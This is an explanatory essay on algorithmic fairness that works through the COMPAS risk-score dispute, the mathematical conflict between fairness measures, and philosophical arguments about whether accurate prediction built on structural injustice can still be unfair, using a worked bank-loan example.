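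In May 2016 ProPublica alleged that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters had obtained the scores of everyone Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, and matched them with later criminal records. COMPAS computes its scores from a questionnaire and does not use race. It scores people from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

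| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Medium or high risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Medium or high risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |

COMPAS erred towards severity with Black defendants and leniency with white defendants. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23%, or 349 of 1,488. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants, at 48% compared with 28% for Black defendants.

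Northpointe replied with a different calculation from the same records. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. This share is the tool's precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), and Northpointe argued that a fair tool should have about the same precision for every group.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminologists from outside Northpointe, criticized the investigation in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They pointed out that ProPublica had not applied established standards for testing bias. When they applied those standards, the scores meant much the same for both races: police rearrested 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants in the low band, 53% and 56% in the medium band, and 73% and 75% in the high band. They also objected that ProPublica had combined medium and high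 risk, and that it had tested the tool on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had developed its reoffending scales for people on probation or parole.

Even when ProPublica counted only high COMPAS scores, rather than lumping medium and high scores together, Black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be false positives. Longer criminal records do not explain the whole difference. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as great for Black defendants as for white ones. After adjustment for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as great.

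According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica applied a cut-off date incorrectly and kept too many reoffenders in its dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorted the precision figures on which Northpointe relied, but it made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates. The false positive rate counts only people who did not reoffend, so extra reoffenders cannot change it.

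Both sides also treated rearrest as if it were reoffending. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If the police catch offenders of one race more often, as in the earlier example of the two districts, all the percentages above could mislead, including those in the tool's favour.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers. Let *p* be a group's base rate, here the share who reoffend, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N*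 people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same precision and false negative rate for two groups, only *p* can differ on the right-hand side, and if it does, the false positive rates must differ too. For example, if the precision is 0.7 and the false negative rate is 0.3, then in a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 50%, the tool correctly flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 150 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 30%. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 30%, it correctly flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 90 of the other 700, a rate of about 13%. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with equal precision for both groups could not also have equal false positive and false negative rates.

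Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result that needs no cut-off. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and people who turn out negative do too. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *a* the average score among its positives and *b* the average among its negatives. Calibrated scores add up to the number of positives in the group, so *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *p*, which rearranges to *b* = (1 − *a*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). Two groups can therefore share the same *a* and *b* only if their base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with *a* equal to 1 and *b* equal to 0. The paper also shows that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of these exceptions. The result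 doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of judges as well as to software.

In Chouldechova's account, a designer can still choose which measures to equalise. If a tool had the same precision and false positive rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, it would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, whereas COMPAS missed 28%. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to give up equal precision, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group. The choice matters because errors can lengthen sentences. If a high score adds 12 months, false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants mean that, among those who would not have reoffended, Black defendants serve on average about two and a half months more.

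The result also limits what removing procedural bias can achieve. A score that fits the record perfectly, in the sense of the previous section, is calibrated in every group, so it will usually fail ProPublica's test wherever the recorded base rates differ. No improvement in the fit short of perfect foresight will change that. Ben Green and Lily Hu warn against concluding that fairness itself is impossible, because a conflict between statistics matters morally only if fairness requires those statistics.

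### Which measures fairness requires

According to the encyclopedia, the principle of treating like cases alike does not settle the dispute. Two people can be alike because they have the same score or because neither will reoffend.

Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that, of eleven statistical criteria, only calibration within groups is necessary for fairness. Without it, the same score would be different evidence about members of different groups, which Hedden regards as treating people differently because of their group. In Hedden's example, people in two rooms each hold a coin marked with its chance of landing heads, and an algorithm reports that mark as the person's score. Using the lender's numbers, one room has 100 coins marked 80% and 100 marked 20%, while the other has 40 marked 80% and 160 marked 20%. If the algorithm predicts heads only for coins marked 80%, it will on average miss 20%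 of the heads in the first room and half of those in the second, although it reads every coin correctly and nobody has an obvious complaint.

Critics reply that the rooms, unlike social groups, have no history. David Gray Grant observes that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so a poor person who would certainly repay may have no way to show it. A credit file is an incomplete record of a borrower, whereas a coin's mark contains everything relevant to its chances. On this view, the lender's creditworthy applicants in group B, half of whom get low scores, have a complaint that no coin-holder has.

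Benjamin Eva also ties fairness to accuracy, but at the group level. Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, requires differences between groups' average scores to match the differences between their base rates, because it seems unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one is riskier. According to the encyclopedia, this intuition may not hold generally. Airports scan everyone's bags, even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden. Most people think this is fair and that singling out the riskier passengers might not be. Bad scores can also easily satisfy base rate tracking. If the lender swapped the 80% and 20% scores in group A, the average would still be 50%, the true base rate, but every individual score would be wrong.

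In 2025 Hu challenged the idea that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. People belong to many groups at once, and a tool calibrated for Black and white people can be badly miscalibrated for other groups they belong to. Only a perfectly accurate tool would be calibrated for every group. A high COMPAS score, for example, meant roughly the same for both races but something quite different for men and women. Eva accepts that we can't expect calibration for every possible group, but replies that people usually care only about socially significant ones. Men and women are such groups, and presumably so are Black women, so this reply narrows Hu's problem without removing it.

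Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King start from care instead of accuracy, arguing in a 2025 article that a decision-maker must care equally about the members of each group. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as *prima facie* evidence that the decision-maker does not. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS produced about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants (805 to 532), and about three for every four among white defendants (349 to 461). This difference suggests a greater willingness to detain Black people needlessly.

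Hellman, who had earlier proposed the same ratio as a warning sign, explains that it cannot be more than that because it depends on base rates as well as on how seriously people take each kind of error. The lender applies one cut-off to equally reliable scores, which suggests equal concern, yet it makes 20 errors of each kind in group A and 8 false positives and 32 false negatives in group B. Unequal base rates do not rule out equal ratios, however. In the worked example for the formula, the tool makes 150 errors of each kind in one group and 90 of each kind in the other, so it passes the equal-ratio test but fails ProPublica's.

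The use of the score matters too. A false positive for reoffending wrongs someone if it leads to jail, but may benefit them if it leads to help with housing or addiction. Robert Long argues that if errors harm one group more, for example because high bail is harder on poor families, fairness calls for a different cut-off for that group. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone's view is the closest to the idea of procedural bias. They call a model unfair if it predicts less well for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Calibration seems a sound minimum for anyone who has to act on a score, but Hedden's argument for requiring nothing more works best for groups without a history.

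### An experiment on fair procedures and fair outcomes

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) have tried to measure how much a fairer procedure improves outcomes. In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, they define a fair procedure as one that applies the same reasoning to similar people from different groups. To measure this fairness, they pair each of 100 people with the most similar person in the other group and use SHAP, a common technique, to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered each person's prediction. A statistical test then compares the two sets of estimates and gives a number between 0 and 1, where a value near 1 means the test found no sign of different reasoning.

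Much the same team used this measure in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*. They used six real datasets and an artificial one, resampling three of the real ones to create unfairness because they showed little. They trained a small neural network on each dataset, first in the ordinary way and then with a penalty whenever the explanations of its predictions for a person and for their nearest match in the other group diverged. They repeated every run ten times. With the penalty, the average score for procedural fairness rose from 0.158 to 0.917, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions fell from 19.1 points to 12.2, so nearly two-thirds of it remained.

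| Dataset | Gap in the data | Ordinary model | Model with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, by sex) | 19.5 points | 18.0 | 15.4 |
| LSAT (law students, by race) | 19.8 | 20.1 | 6.3 |
| COMPAS (reoffending, by race) | 13.2 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Artificial data | 29.5 | 33.6 | 22.2 |

On the COMPAS data the gap grew slightly. The ordinary model already scored 0.619 for procedural fairness, so the penalty had less to correct. But the model's gap was nearly twice the gap in the data, both before and after the penalty was applied. The system was widening the gap, most likely through the cut-off that turns probabilities into yes-or-no answers. That is a procedural bias by the definition in the previous section, but the team's measure did not detect it because it covers only the reasons behind a score, not what happens to the score afterwards.

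On the law school data the opposite happened, and the gap fell far below the one in the records. If the model had only stopped adding its own unfairness, the gap would have stayed near 20 points. The penalty pushes a model to treat similar people alike even where the records treat them differently, so it can also cancel some reflective bias. The cut-off may have helped too, since it can narrow a gap as well as widen one. The average fall of seven points therefore doesn't measure the effect of removing procedural bias alone.

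The artificial data give clearer evidence that outcomes can remain unequal even when a model's reasoning is fair. The team made the records gradually more biased while keeping the model's reasoning fair by their measure, and the gap in outcomes grew steadily. When they trained models to equalise outcomes directly, the gap shrank, but the models did this by counting membership of the disadvantaged group in a person's favour.

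The measure itself is open to doubt. It is a *p*-value, so it reflects the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the size of the difference. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, explanations computed after the fact cannot certify that a model's procedure is fair, and researchers have shown that people can deliberately build discriminatory models whose SHAP explanations look innocent. Nobody in the experiments on reducing procedural bias was trying to cheat, but a training penalty on explanations rewards a model for having explanations that match.

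### Comparison with human deciders

Whether a flawed system is worth using depends partly on what it would replace. Flores and colleagues wrote their rejoinder because they feared policymakers would go back to unaided judgement, which decades of research had found less accurate than statistical tools at predicting reoffending. They accepted that the justice system might well be biased against poor minorities, through policing, prosecution and judges, but argued that a tool built on objective data could still reduce that bias.

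*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, is the best-known study of this possibility. They trained an algorithm on past bail cases in New York City and simulated what would have happened if it had decided whom to release. They estimated that it could have cut crime by up to about a quarter while jailing as many people as the judges did, or cut the number in jail by about 40% with no more crime, in both cases while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. Following a second model, which only predicted what judges would do, would also have produced better results than the judges' actual decisions. This suggests that some of the gain came from applying the judges' own standards consistently. These were simulations, however, and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

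Judges in Kentucky received bail recommendations based on risk scores but could depart from them. Alex Albright's 2019 study found that they were more likely to override a recommendation by imposing cash bail on a Black defendant than on a white one. Judges sometimes know things that a score leaves out, but this would explain the pattern only if the extra information counted against Black defendants more often. Otherwise, the judges' discretion added a disparity that the recommendations did not contain, and following the recommendations consistently would have removed it. The recommendations could also have had a racial disparity of their own, which consistency would have preserved, much as the St George's program applied its penalty for a non-European name to every applicant who had one.

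Consistency also has a drawback that inconsistent human judgment does not. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman consider a lender whose data happens to include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted, so its algorithm learns to score applicants with that name lower. They see no particular wrong in one arbitrary refusal. But if every lender uses the same algorithm, or trains its own on the same data, a creditworthy Jamila cannot borrow anywhere.

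## Why a system without procedural bias can still be unfair

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B. The only information it has that helps predict repayment is whether an applicant's savings are high or low. In both groups, 90% of applicants with high savings would repay, and so would 60% of those with low savings. Because employers used to deny members of group B well-paid jobs and lenders used to deny them mortgages, only 300 of the group's applicants have high savings, compared with 700 in group A. The bank doesn't know who belongs to which group. It approves everyone with high savings and refuses everyone else.

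| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High savings, approved, would repay | 630 | 270 |
| High savings, approved, would not repay | 70 | 30 |
| Low savings, refused, would repay | 180 | 420 |
| Low savings, refused, would not repay | 120 | 280 |

The bank approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B. Of the people who would have repaid, it refuses 22% in group A (180 of 810) and 61% in group B (420 of 690).

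Profit alone could explain the bank's rule. If a $1,000 loan earns $200 in interest when it is repaid and loses the full $1,000 when the borrower defaults, the bank makes an average of $80 per loan to high savers (0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000) and loses an average of $280 per loan to low savers.

However, the rule widens the gap between the groups. The average chance of repayment is 81% in group A and 69% in group B, so the cut-off turns a 12-point difference in repayment into a 40-point difference in approval. Under the strict standard given earlier, a system without procedural bias must not widen gaps when it turns scores into decisions, so the additional 28 points come from the procedure. A bank with perfect foresight would avoid this fault by approving exactly the people who would repay, 81% of group A and 69% of group B. The remaining 12 points exist because people with low savings are less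 able to repay and past exclusion left more of group B with low savings, so better predictions cannot remove them.

### The argument in four premises

The case for calling the bank unfair, even if nothing is wrong with its procedure, runs as follows:

1. The procedure treats like cases alike and estimates accurately.
2. Injustice produced the difference to which the procedure responds.
3. Acting on that difference burdens people whom the injustice has already wronged.
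4. It is unfair to burden them in this way.

One reply is that the bank followed fair rules, and that fair rules justify whatever result they produce. The political philosopher John Rawls explained in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) when this is true. Sometimes we know the right result and have a procedure that is sure to produce it, as when two people want equal shares of a cake and the one who cuts it takes the last piece. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. We know that trials should convict all the guilty and nobody else, but even a well-run trial sometimes convicts an innocent person. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard for the result. If gamblers make fair bets and nobody cheats, any division of the money at the end is fair because it came from a fair procedure.

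If credit should go to the people who will repay, the bank's procedure is imperfect in the way a trial is, because it can reach the wrong result. Perfect foresight would remove those errors, but it wouldn't show that repayment is the right standard. To defend its decisions only by pointing to its rules, the bank would need what Rawls called pure procedural justice, in which a result is fair because a fair procedure produced it. Rawls thought a procedure could justify its results this way only against a background of just institutions.

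Suppose two gamblers have 100 chips each, and one steals 50 from the other before they play an honest game at even odds. On average they will finish with 150 chips and 50, and the honest game does not make that division fair. Group B comes to the bank in much the same position as the player with 50 chips. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) apply Rawls's distinction to algorithms and similarly conclude that the fairness of an algorithmic procedure will often depend on whether its outcomes meet standards of justice independent of the procedure.

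This doesn't yet prove that the bank is unfair. The casino did not steal the chips, and perhaps it owes the victim nothing. But the bank can't show that it is fair by its rules alone, so each premise needs to be examined.

### Whether the bank treats like cases alike

"Estimates accurately" can mean two things. The bank's estimates are calibrated, since 90% of high savers and 60% of low savers repay in each group. But its decisions are right for 75% of group A (630 + 120) and 55% of group B (270 + 280). The gap arises because most of group B has low savings, which are weaker evidence than high savings. A 60% chance of repayment leaves more doubt than a 90% chance. So the premise is true of the actual bank if accuracy means calibration, and it would be true in both senses of a bank with perfect foresight.

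Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reject the other half of the premise, that the bank treats like cases alike. They imagine a highly accurate mortgage algorithm and several applicants with the same high risk of default. One is a single mother whose career has gaps because she had no affordable childcare near her home or work. Two are a couple in a formerly redlined district, where lenders refused to lend because of who lived there. Its schools are underfunded and a polluting highway runs close by. Another applicant has suffered no comparable injustice. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that treating all these applicants alike makes the procedure itself unjust, not only its result.

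They describe structural injustice as a confounding variable, a hidden common cause of both the facts on a loan application and the risk of default. Even a neighbourhood's average temperature might help to predict default, because formerly redlined neighbourhoods have more pavement and fewer trees, which makes them hotter. Such predictions stay accurate for as long as the injustice lasts, so a developer who checks only accuracy will not notice the problem.

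Their alternative, "wide procedural justice", requires lenders to consider how injustice has affected each applicant's position and not to decide how to treat someone from a score alone. If a lender is reasonably certain that injustice has disadvantaged one of two apparently similar applicants, that applicant should get a more lenient rate. If the lender is unsure, it should give the applicant the benefit of the doubt while it looks for more information.

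A banker might object that the applicants are alike in the only respect that concerns a bank, their risk of default. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach answer that the rule of treating like cases alike is incomplete until someone decides which similarities count, and that this is a moral decision. They are surely right, but that doesn't show that the bank has decided wrongly. They also concede that a sceptic could accept all their practical conclusions and deny only that *procedural* justice requires them. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as "the procedure". Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach include the human response to a score, while the definition of procedural bias used here covers only the system and its decision rule.

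Their proposal also depends heavily on human deliberation. They argue against snap judgments because they assume that decision-makers are more likely to have biases that agree with existing injustice than biases that oppose it. But that assumption is also a reason to doubt slow judgments. The Kentucky judges used this kind of discretion when they departed from bail recommendations more harshly for Black defendants.

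### Whether injustice produced the difference

The loan example assumes that exclusion caused the difference in savings. In real cases someone has to show this, and the injustice may have no obvious culprit. The philosopher Iris Marion Young called an injustice structural when social processes together threaten large groups with domination, or deprive them of the means to develop their abilities, while giving others wide opportunities. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, retell her example of Sandy, a mother who becomes homeless. Sandy needs a home that suits her children and is within reach of her job, but rents are high and landlords want a deposit. No landlord or estate agent mistreats her and no discriminatory law keeps her out, but many ordinary decisions together leave her with nowhere to live.

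Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach distinguish structural injustice from historical injustice, which they define as severe past wrongs for which the victims and their descendants never received restitution. In their simplified picture, historical injustice can cause a group's disadvantage, and structural injustice explains why it persists. Group B's lack of savings began with historical injustice. It becomes structural too if people without savings can't get loans, and so can't buy the homes or start the businesses that would give them savings.

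Injustice can also shape a system before anyone collects data for it. Lin and Chen report that in the United States, research on cystic fibrosis receives 3.4 times as much funding per patient as research on sickle cell anaemia, another genetic disease of similar severity. Cystic fibrosis mostly affects white people, while sickle cell anaemia mostly affects Black people. A developer who chooses projects based on available funding might build a tool that diagnoses cystic fibrosis perfectly in patients of every race, and the tool would still widen the gap in care. Lin and Chen count this kind of interaction between a system and its surroundings as AI bias.

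Injustice often explains only part of a difference between groups. Group B has 400 fewer high savers than group A, and people with low savings are 30 percentage points less likely to repay than people with high savings. This produces the 12-point gap in repayment (400 × 0.3 = 120 people out of 1,000). Suppose group B is also younger on average, and age alone accounts for 100 of the 400 missing high savers. Then only nine of the 12 points come from exclusion. The bank's files would look the same in either case, because they record how much people have saved but not why.

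### Who bears the burden

Low savings don't always result from injustice. If past exclusion had never happened and group B had saved as much as group A, 300 of group B's applicants would still have had low savings. Exclusion therefore accounts for 400 of the bank's 700 refusals in group B, but the bank can't tell which 400. It also refuses 300 people in group A, some of whom may have lost their savings through other injustices.

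A refusal does not always leave someone worse off, because a default can do more damage. Of the 700 people in group B whom the bank refuses, 280 would have defaulted. Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, makes this point with an invented character, Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company has helped drive up the cost of housing. Mandy's landlord evicts her to renovate and raise the rent, and she applies for a loan. Under public pressure, the company has made its lending algorithm comply with a standard measure of equal opportunity. Mandy receives the maximum amount, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice. But rents are as high as before, and she will probably accumulate debts that she cannot repay. Kasirzadeh concludes that a "fair" allocation may make no real difference while the underlying injustice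 continues, and may even leave someone like Mandy worse off in the long run.

The burden is clearest for the 420 people in group B who would have repaid. Many of them lost the chance to save and are now refused a loan because they have no savings. The same refusal may also hurt some people more than others. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach imagine a lender turning down two women in similar positions, Ana, who is Black, and Betty, who is white. Ana may suffer more because the refusal combines with disadvantages she will face in later decisions about other parts of her life.

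If the bank could predict perfectly, it would refuse only people who would default, and a loan might well harm them. But about 120 more people in group B would be able to repay if exclusion had not reduced their savings. Refusing them may be in their interest now, but only because of that earlier exclusion. The premise is therefore true of many of the people the bank refuses, but not all, and it is weakest when the bank's predictions are most accurate.

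### Three accounts of the wrong

In Deborah Hellman's view, the bank compounds an injustice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hellman holds that anyone who deals with victims of injustice has a moral reason not to carry that injustice forward or extend it into other areas of life. Group B's exclusion began in jobs and housing, and the bank extends it into credit. The bank has a moral reason not to do this even though it had no part in the original wrong and its estimates are correct.

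Other reasons can outweigh this one. With the figures above, lending to all 700 low savers in group B would cost the bank about $196,000, while its loans to high savers in both groups earn it only $80,000. Hellman's account does not require the bank to take a ruinous loss. It implies that refusing these people is morally bad in one respect, even when the bank has good reason to refuse, and that a bank that could avoid the refusals cheaply should do so. This makes the account easier to defend, but it also means that a refusal it counts as unfair may still be permissible.

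Benjamin Eidelson looks at consequences instead. On his view, banks and other institutions should care about "patterned inequality", in which wealth and status follow visible social lines such as race, because that pattern is harmful. The concern is whether the bank's decisions help sustain the pattern, not whether they extend a particular past wrong.

The two accounts agree about the loan example but can disagree about other cases. The encyclopedia reports that the office-supply chain Staples offered lower online prices in certain postcodes, which were wealthier on average, because its algorithm cut prices wherever a competitor had a store. If mainly one racial group paid the higher prices, Eidelson would have a reason to object. Hellman would have one only if the location of the stores or customers reflected an earlier injustice. Hellman might have a reason to object where Eidelson would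 not if a lender turned someone down for having no savings after a fraudster had stolen them. The refusal would carry an earlier wrong forward but add nothing to any inequality between groups. Eidelson's account also gives a small bank less reason to worry if group B can easily borrow elsewhere, because the bank's refusals would then hardly affect the overall pattern.

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone think a gap in accuracy between groups can be unfair because of the circumstances that produced it, even if the same gap would not matter in every possible world. They call this view "situated predictive justice", and they object when a model's makers could reasonably have made it more accurate for a disadvantaged group. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) explains that, on this view, closing the gap becomes more urgent as the background injustice gets worse.

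Suppose the bank could cheaply obtain rent records that divide the 700 low savers in group B into 400 people, of whom 90% would repay, and 300 people, of whom only 20% would. If the bank approved the 400, it would make the right decision for 87% of group B instead of 55%. A bank that ignores the records is unfair by Lazar and Stone's standard, as long as using them would not make its decisions about group A much worse.

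But a bank with perfect foresight would be right about everyone in both groups, so their principle gives no grounds for objecting to it. Hellman and Eidelson can still object to the remaining 12 points. Anyone who believes that even flawless prediction can be unfair therefore needs an argument more like theirs.

### Putting the fault elsewhere

Many people would say the fault lies with the world and not the bank, so the government, or whoever excluded group B, should make up for the damage, and the bank should keep lending to people who can repay. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a paper in Oxford University's research archive, supports this position with the example of Taylor Swift. Swift is white, heterosexual and conventionally good-looking, so she probably benefits from several kinds of injustice, and every ticket she sells adds to the resulting inequality. Yet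 it seems absurd to say she acts wrongly by selling tickets, even if the state ought to tax her and redistribute the money. Similarly, a family without racist attitudes may sell its house because other people's racism is about to lower the price. Such sales can recreate segregation, but it is hard to believe that each family has a duty to stay and take the loss.

These cases are good evidence against the broad principle that every contribution to injustice is wrong, but weaker evidence against Hellman's view. The bank turns away many applicants in group B because of what an injustice did to them, whereas Swift turns no one away for that reason. Hellman's reason can also be outweighed, and a family might have ample reason to sell.

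Lin and Chen adopt Young's view that everyone who takes part in an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it. On that view, even if the bank did nothing wrong, it has to do its part in collective efforts at reform, and so do many people who have never seen its software.

Another way to defend the procedure is to separate its fairness from the justice of its results. Hinsch (2026) argues in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that procedural fairness between groups depends on a single formal condition, that a system's predictions be equally reliable for each group. The bank meets this condition because, in both groups, 90% of the people it approves repay and 40% of the people it refuses would have defaulted.

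Hinsch knows that error rates will then usually differ, because the measures conflict, but does not think this shows unfairness. An airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb can work out his own risk of a false alarm from the rate at which the system wrongly flags harmless people. The security staff don't know that he is harmless, and Hinsch denies that they must always act on what passengers know about themselves. Similarly, the 61% refusal rate among group B's good borrowers describes the risk to someone who will certainly repay, but the bank doesn't know who those people are.

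Hinsch holds that the results must also meet two requirements of distributive justice. The burdens on individuals must be in proportion to what the scoring achieves, and they must fit a just overall distribution of benefits and burdens. Proportionality must hold for the worst-off applicants as well as the average one. For example, a low credit score for moving house often may harm someone with a low income and little education far more than a well-paid professional. Hinsch could therefore agree that the loan example ends in injustice, and would disagree only with the claim that the procedure was unfair.

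With this division, developers know what they can test. Its weakness is that a system can easily achieve equal reliability by using less evidence. A bank that deliberately ignored rent records to keep lending to group B low would still see 90% of its borrowers in each group repay. Hinsch also expects a system to be reasonably accurate and to use the available evidence, which might rule out the bank's approach, but comparing repayment rates between the groups would not reveal it.

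Hinsch also objects to talk of unfairness to groups because it implies, puzzlingly, that a group could be treated unfairly when none of its members were. But Hellman's argument does not require a group to be wronged in this way. A woman in group B who would have repaid a loan can complain on her own behalf that the bank has made her suffer again because of an earlier wrong.

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* goes further and objects to using the word "bias" in cases like this. In its own loan example, an algorithm lends less often to an ethnic minority. The difference disappears once researchers control for income, assets, education and credit history, all of which discrimination has made worse. Some people will call this algorithm biased, and others will say that it assesses borrowers correctly. According to the paper, most definitions of bias in the literature settle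 this disagreement by making two controversial assumptions, that an egalitarian theory of justice is correct and that any contribution to an unjust situation is wrong.

The paper argues that this matters because a public accusation of bias is also a demand that someone change or abandon an algorithm. Lawmakers, ethics committees and campaigners may make such a demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. A disagreement is reasonable only if it would persist between people who reason flawlessly and have equally good evidence and adequate moral motives.

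A medical example shows how the rule works. Trained staff detect 90% of patients with a serious form of diabetic eye disease. An algorithm detects 97% in ethnic group M and 100% in everyone else. Every group gets better care than before, but the algorithm creates an inequality. Egalitarians will object to this, but people who think justice requires only that everyone have enough may not, so under the paper's rule a regulator could not call the algorithm biased. If the algorithm detected only 89% in group M, doctors who used it for everyone would give those patients less than the normal standard of care. The paper argues that people who hold any reasonable theory of justice would object to that.

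The proposed definition therefore counts an algorithm as biased against a group if it is less accurate for that group, if using it violates even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice, and if nobody can reasonably deny that its users are shirking their responsibilities. The bank meets the first condition, since its decisions are correct less often for group B (55% against 75%). It may also meet the second, because even libertarian standards condemn wealth gained by force or coercion. But reasonable people disagree about whether a bank has a responsibility to repair the effects of past exclusion, so the definition would probably not count the bank as biased. It could never count a bank with perfect foresight as biased, because that bank would be equally accurate for everyone.

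This is mainly an argument about what people may publicly demand, and it leaves open whether the bank is unfair. The paper allows that an algorithm could be objectionable even though nobody may impose that verdict on others, and it doesn't apply its argument to philosophical debate or to a chief executive's decision about her own company's software. It also puts the burden of justification on the bank's critics, but the bank also has power over its applicants, some of whom could reasonably disagree with the rule it uses to refuse them.

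### Evidence that depends on injustice

Both sides so far have asked what the bank does with a difference that injustice produced. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti ask whether the evidence behind a decision would still be evidence if the injustice had not occurred. They compare two imaginary police systems. One uses historical crime data to forecast where crime will happen and sends extra patrols there. The other has cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage for suspects and sends officers to the area.

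The cameras and the forecasts both send police to minority neighbourhoods more often, because segregation and poverty have concentrated violent crime there. Both therefore expose innocent residents to more searches, mistaken arrests and shootings. Loi and colleagues nevertheless find the forecasts more troubling and argue that existing theories cannot explain why. Hellman's account applies equally to both systems, since each adds a new burden to an old injustice. Lazar and Stone's account does not distinguish them either, because both operate in the same unjust society. Prediction is also not objectionable in itself, since few people mind when police expect trouble at a large event and send officers in advance.

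Their test has four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar world without the unjust mechanism, and ask whether the evidence would still support the conclusion.
4. If it would, the evidence passes. Otherwise it fails.

(They used the language model Claude 3.7 to help formulate the principle behind the test, and then revised its suggestions extensively.)

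Past crime predicts future crime in some neighbourhoods because redlining led to segregation, which led to neglected districts with poor schools, few jobs and concentrated poverty. Without that history the pattern would probably disappear, so forecasts based on it fail the test of whether the evidence would still be reliable in a just society. Camera footage passes because a camera would record whoever is in front of it in a just society too. A forecast of pickpocketing at a busy station also passes, because crowds and distraction attract thieves with or without injustice.

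Evidence that fails the test can still be used. Loi and colleagues say that the police, or anyone else, should be more cautious when using it to impose a burden. If officials use it to help people, the failure is a further reason to act on it. A city could respond to the same crime figures with better street lighting or community mediation instead of more searches.

Their medical cases are closer to the bank case. Suppose a scarce drug works less well in people with type 2 diabetes, and injustice has made diabetes more common in some communities. The drug would work less well in diabetic patients even in a just world, so a hospital that considers diabetes is using evidence that passes. Now suppose that poor patients benefit less because they miss follow-up appointments or have nowhere to store the medicine. In a fairer world, poverty would not predict a smaller benefit, so the evidence fails.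 The difference also matters in practice, because transport and housing support could make the drug work for poor patients, whereas the hospital's allocation decisions can't change how the drug acts in people with diabetes.

In the loan example, savings pass the test. They help people to repay when they lose a job or fall ill, and presumably would in a just world too. If group B had never suffered exclusion, 90% of high savers and 60% of low savers would still repay. Membership of group B, or a postcode that reveals it, fails. It predicts repayment now, when 69% of group B repay against 81% of the other group, but without the exclusion it would not, because both groups would repay at 81%. The test therefore supports an objection to a bank that lends by postcode, but adds none to the bank described here, which lends by savings. Hellman's reason applies to both banks. Loi and colleagues accept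 that evidence which passes the test can still compound an injustice, as in the case of diabetes, so passing does not show that using the evidence is fair.

They discuss two difficulties with the test. The first is that structural injustice may have shaped society so deeply that nobody can imagine removing it while leaving the rest in place. They reply that this is overstated, because the optics of a camera and the chemistry of a drug don't depend on housing policy. The second is that nobody can observe a world without the injustice. They reply that reasonable confidence about what it would be like is enough. Eyewitnesses would almost certainly still be useful in a just society, while postcodes would probably stop predicting who repays a loan.

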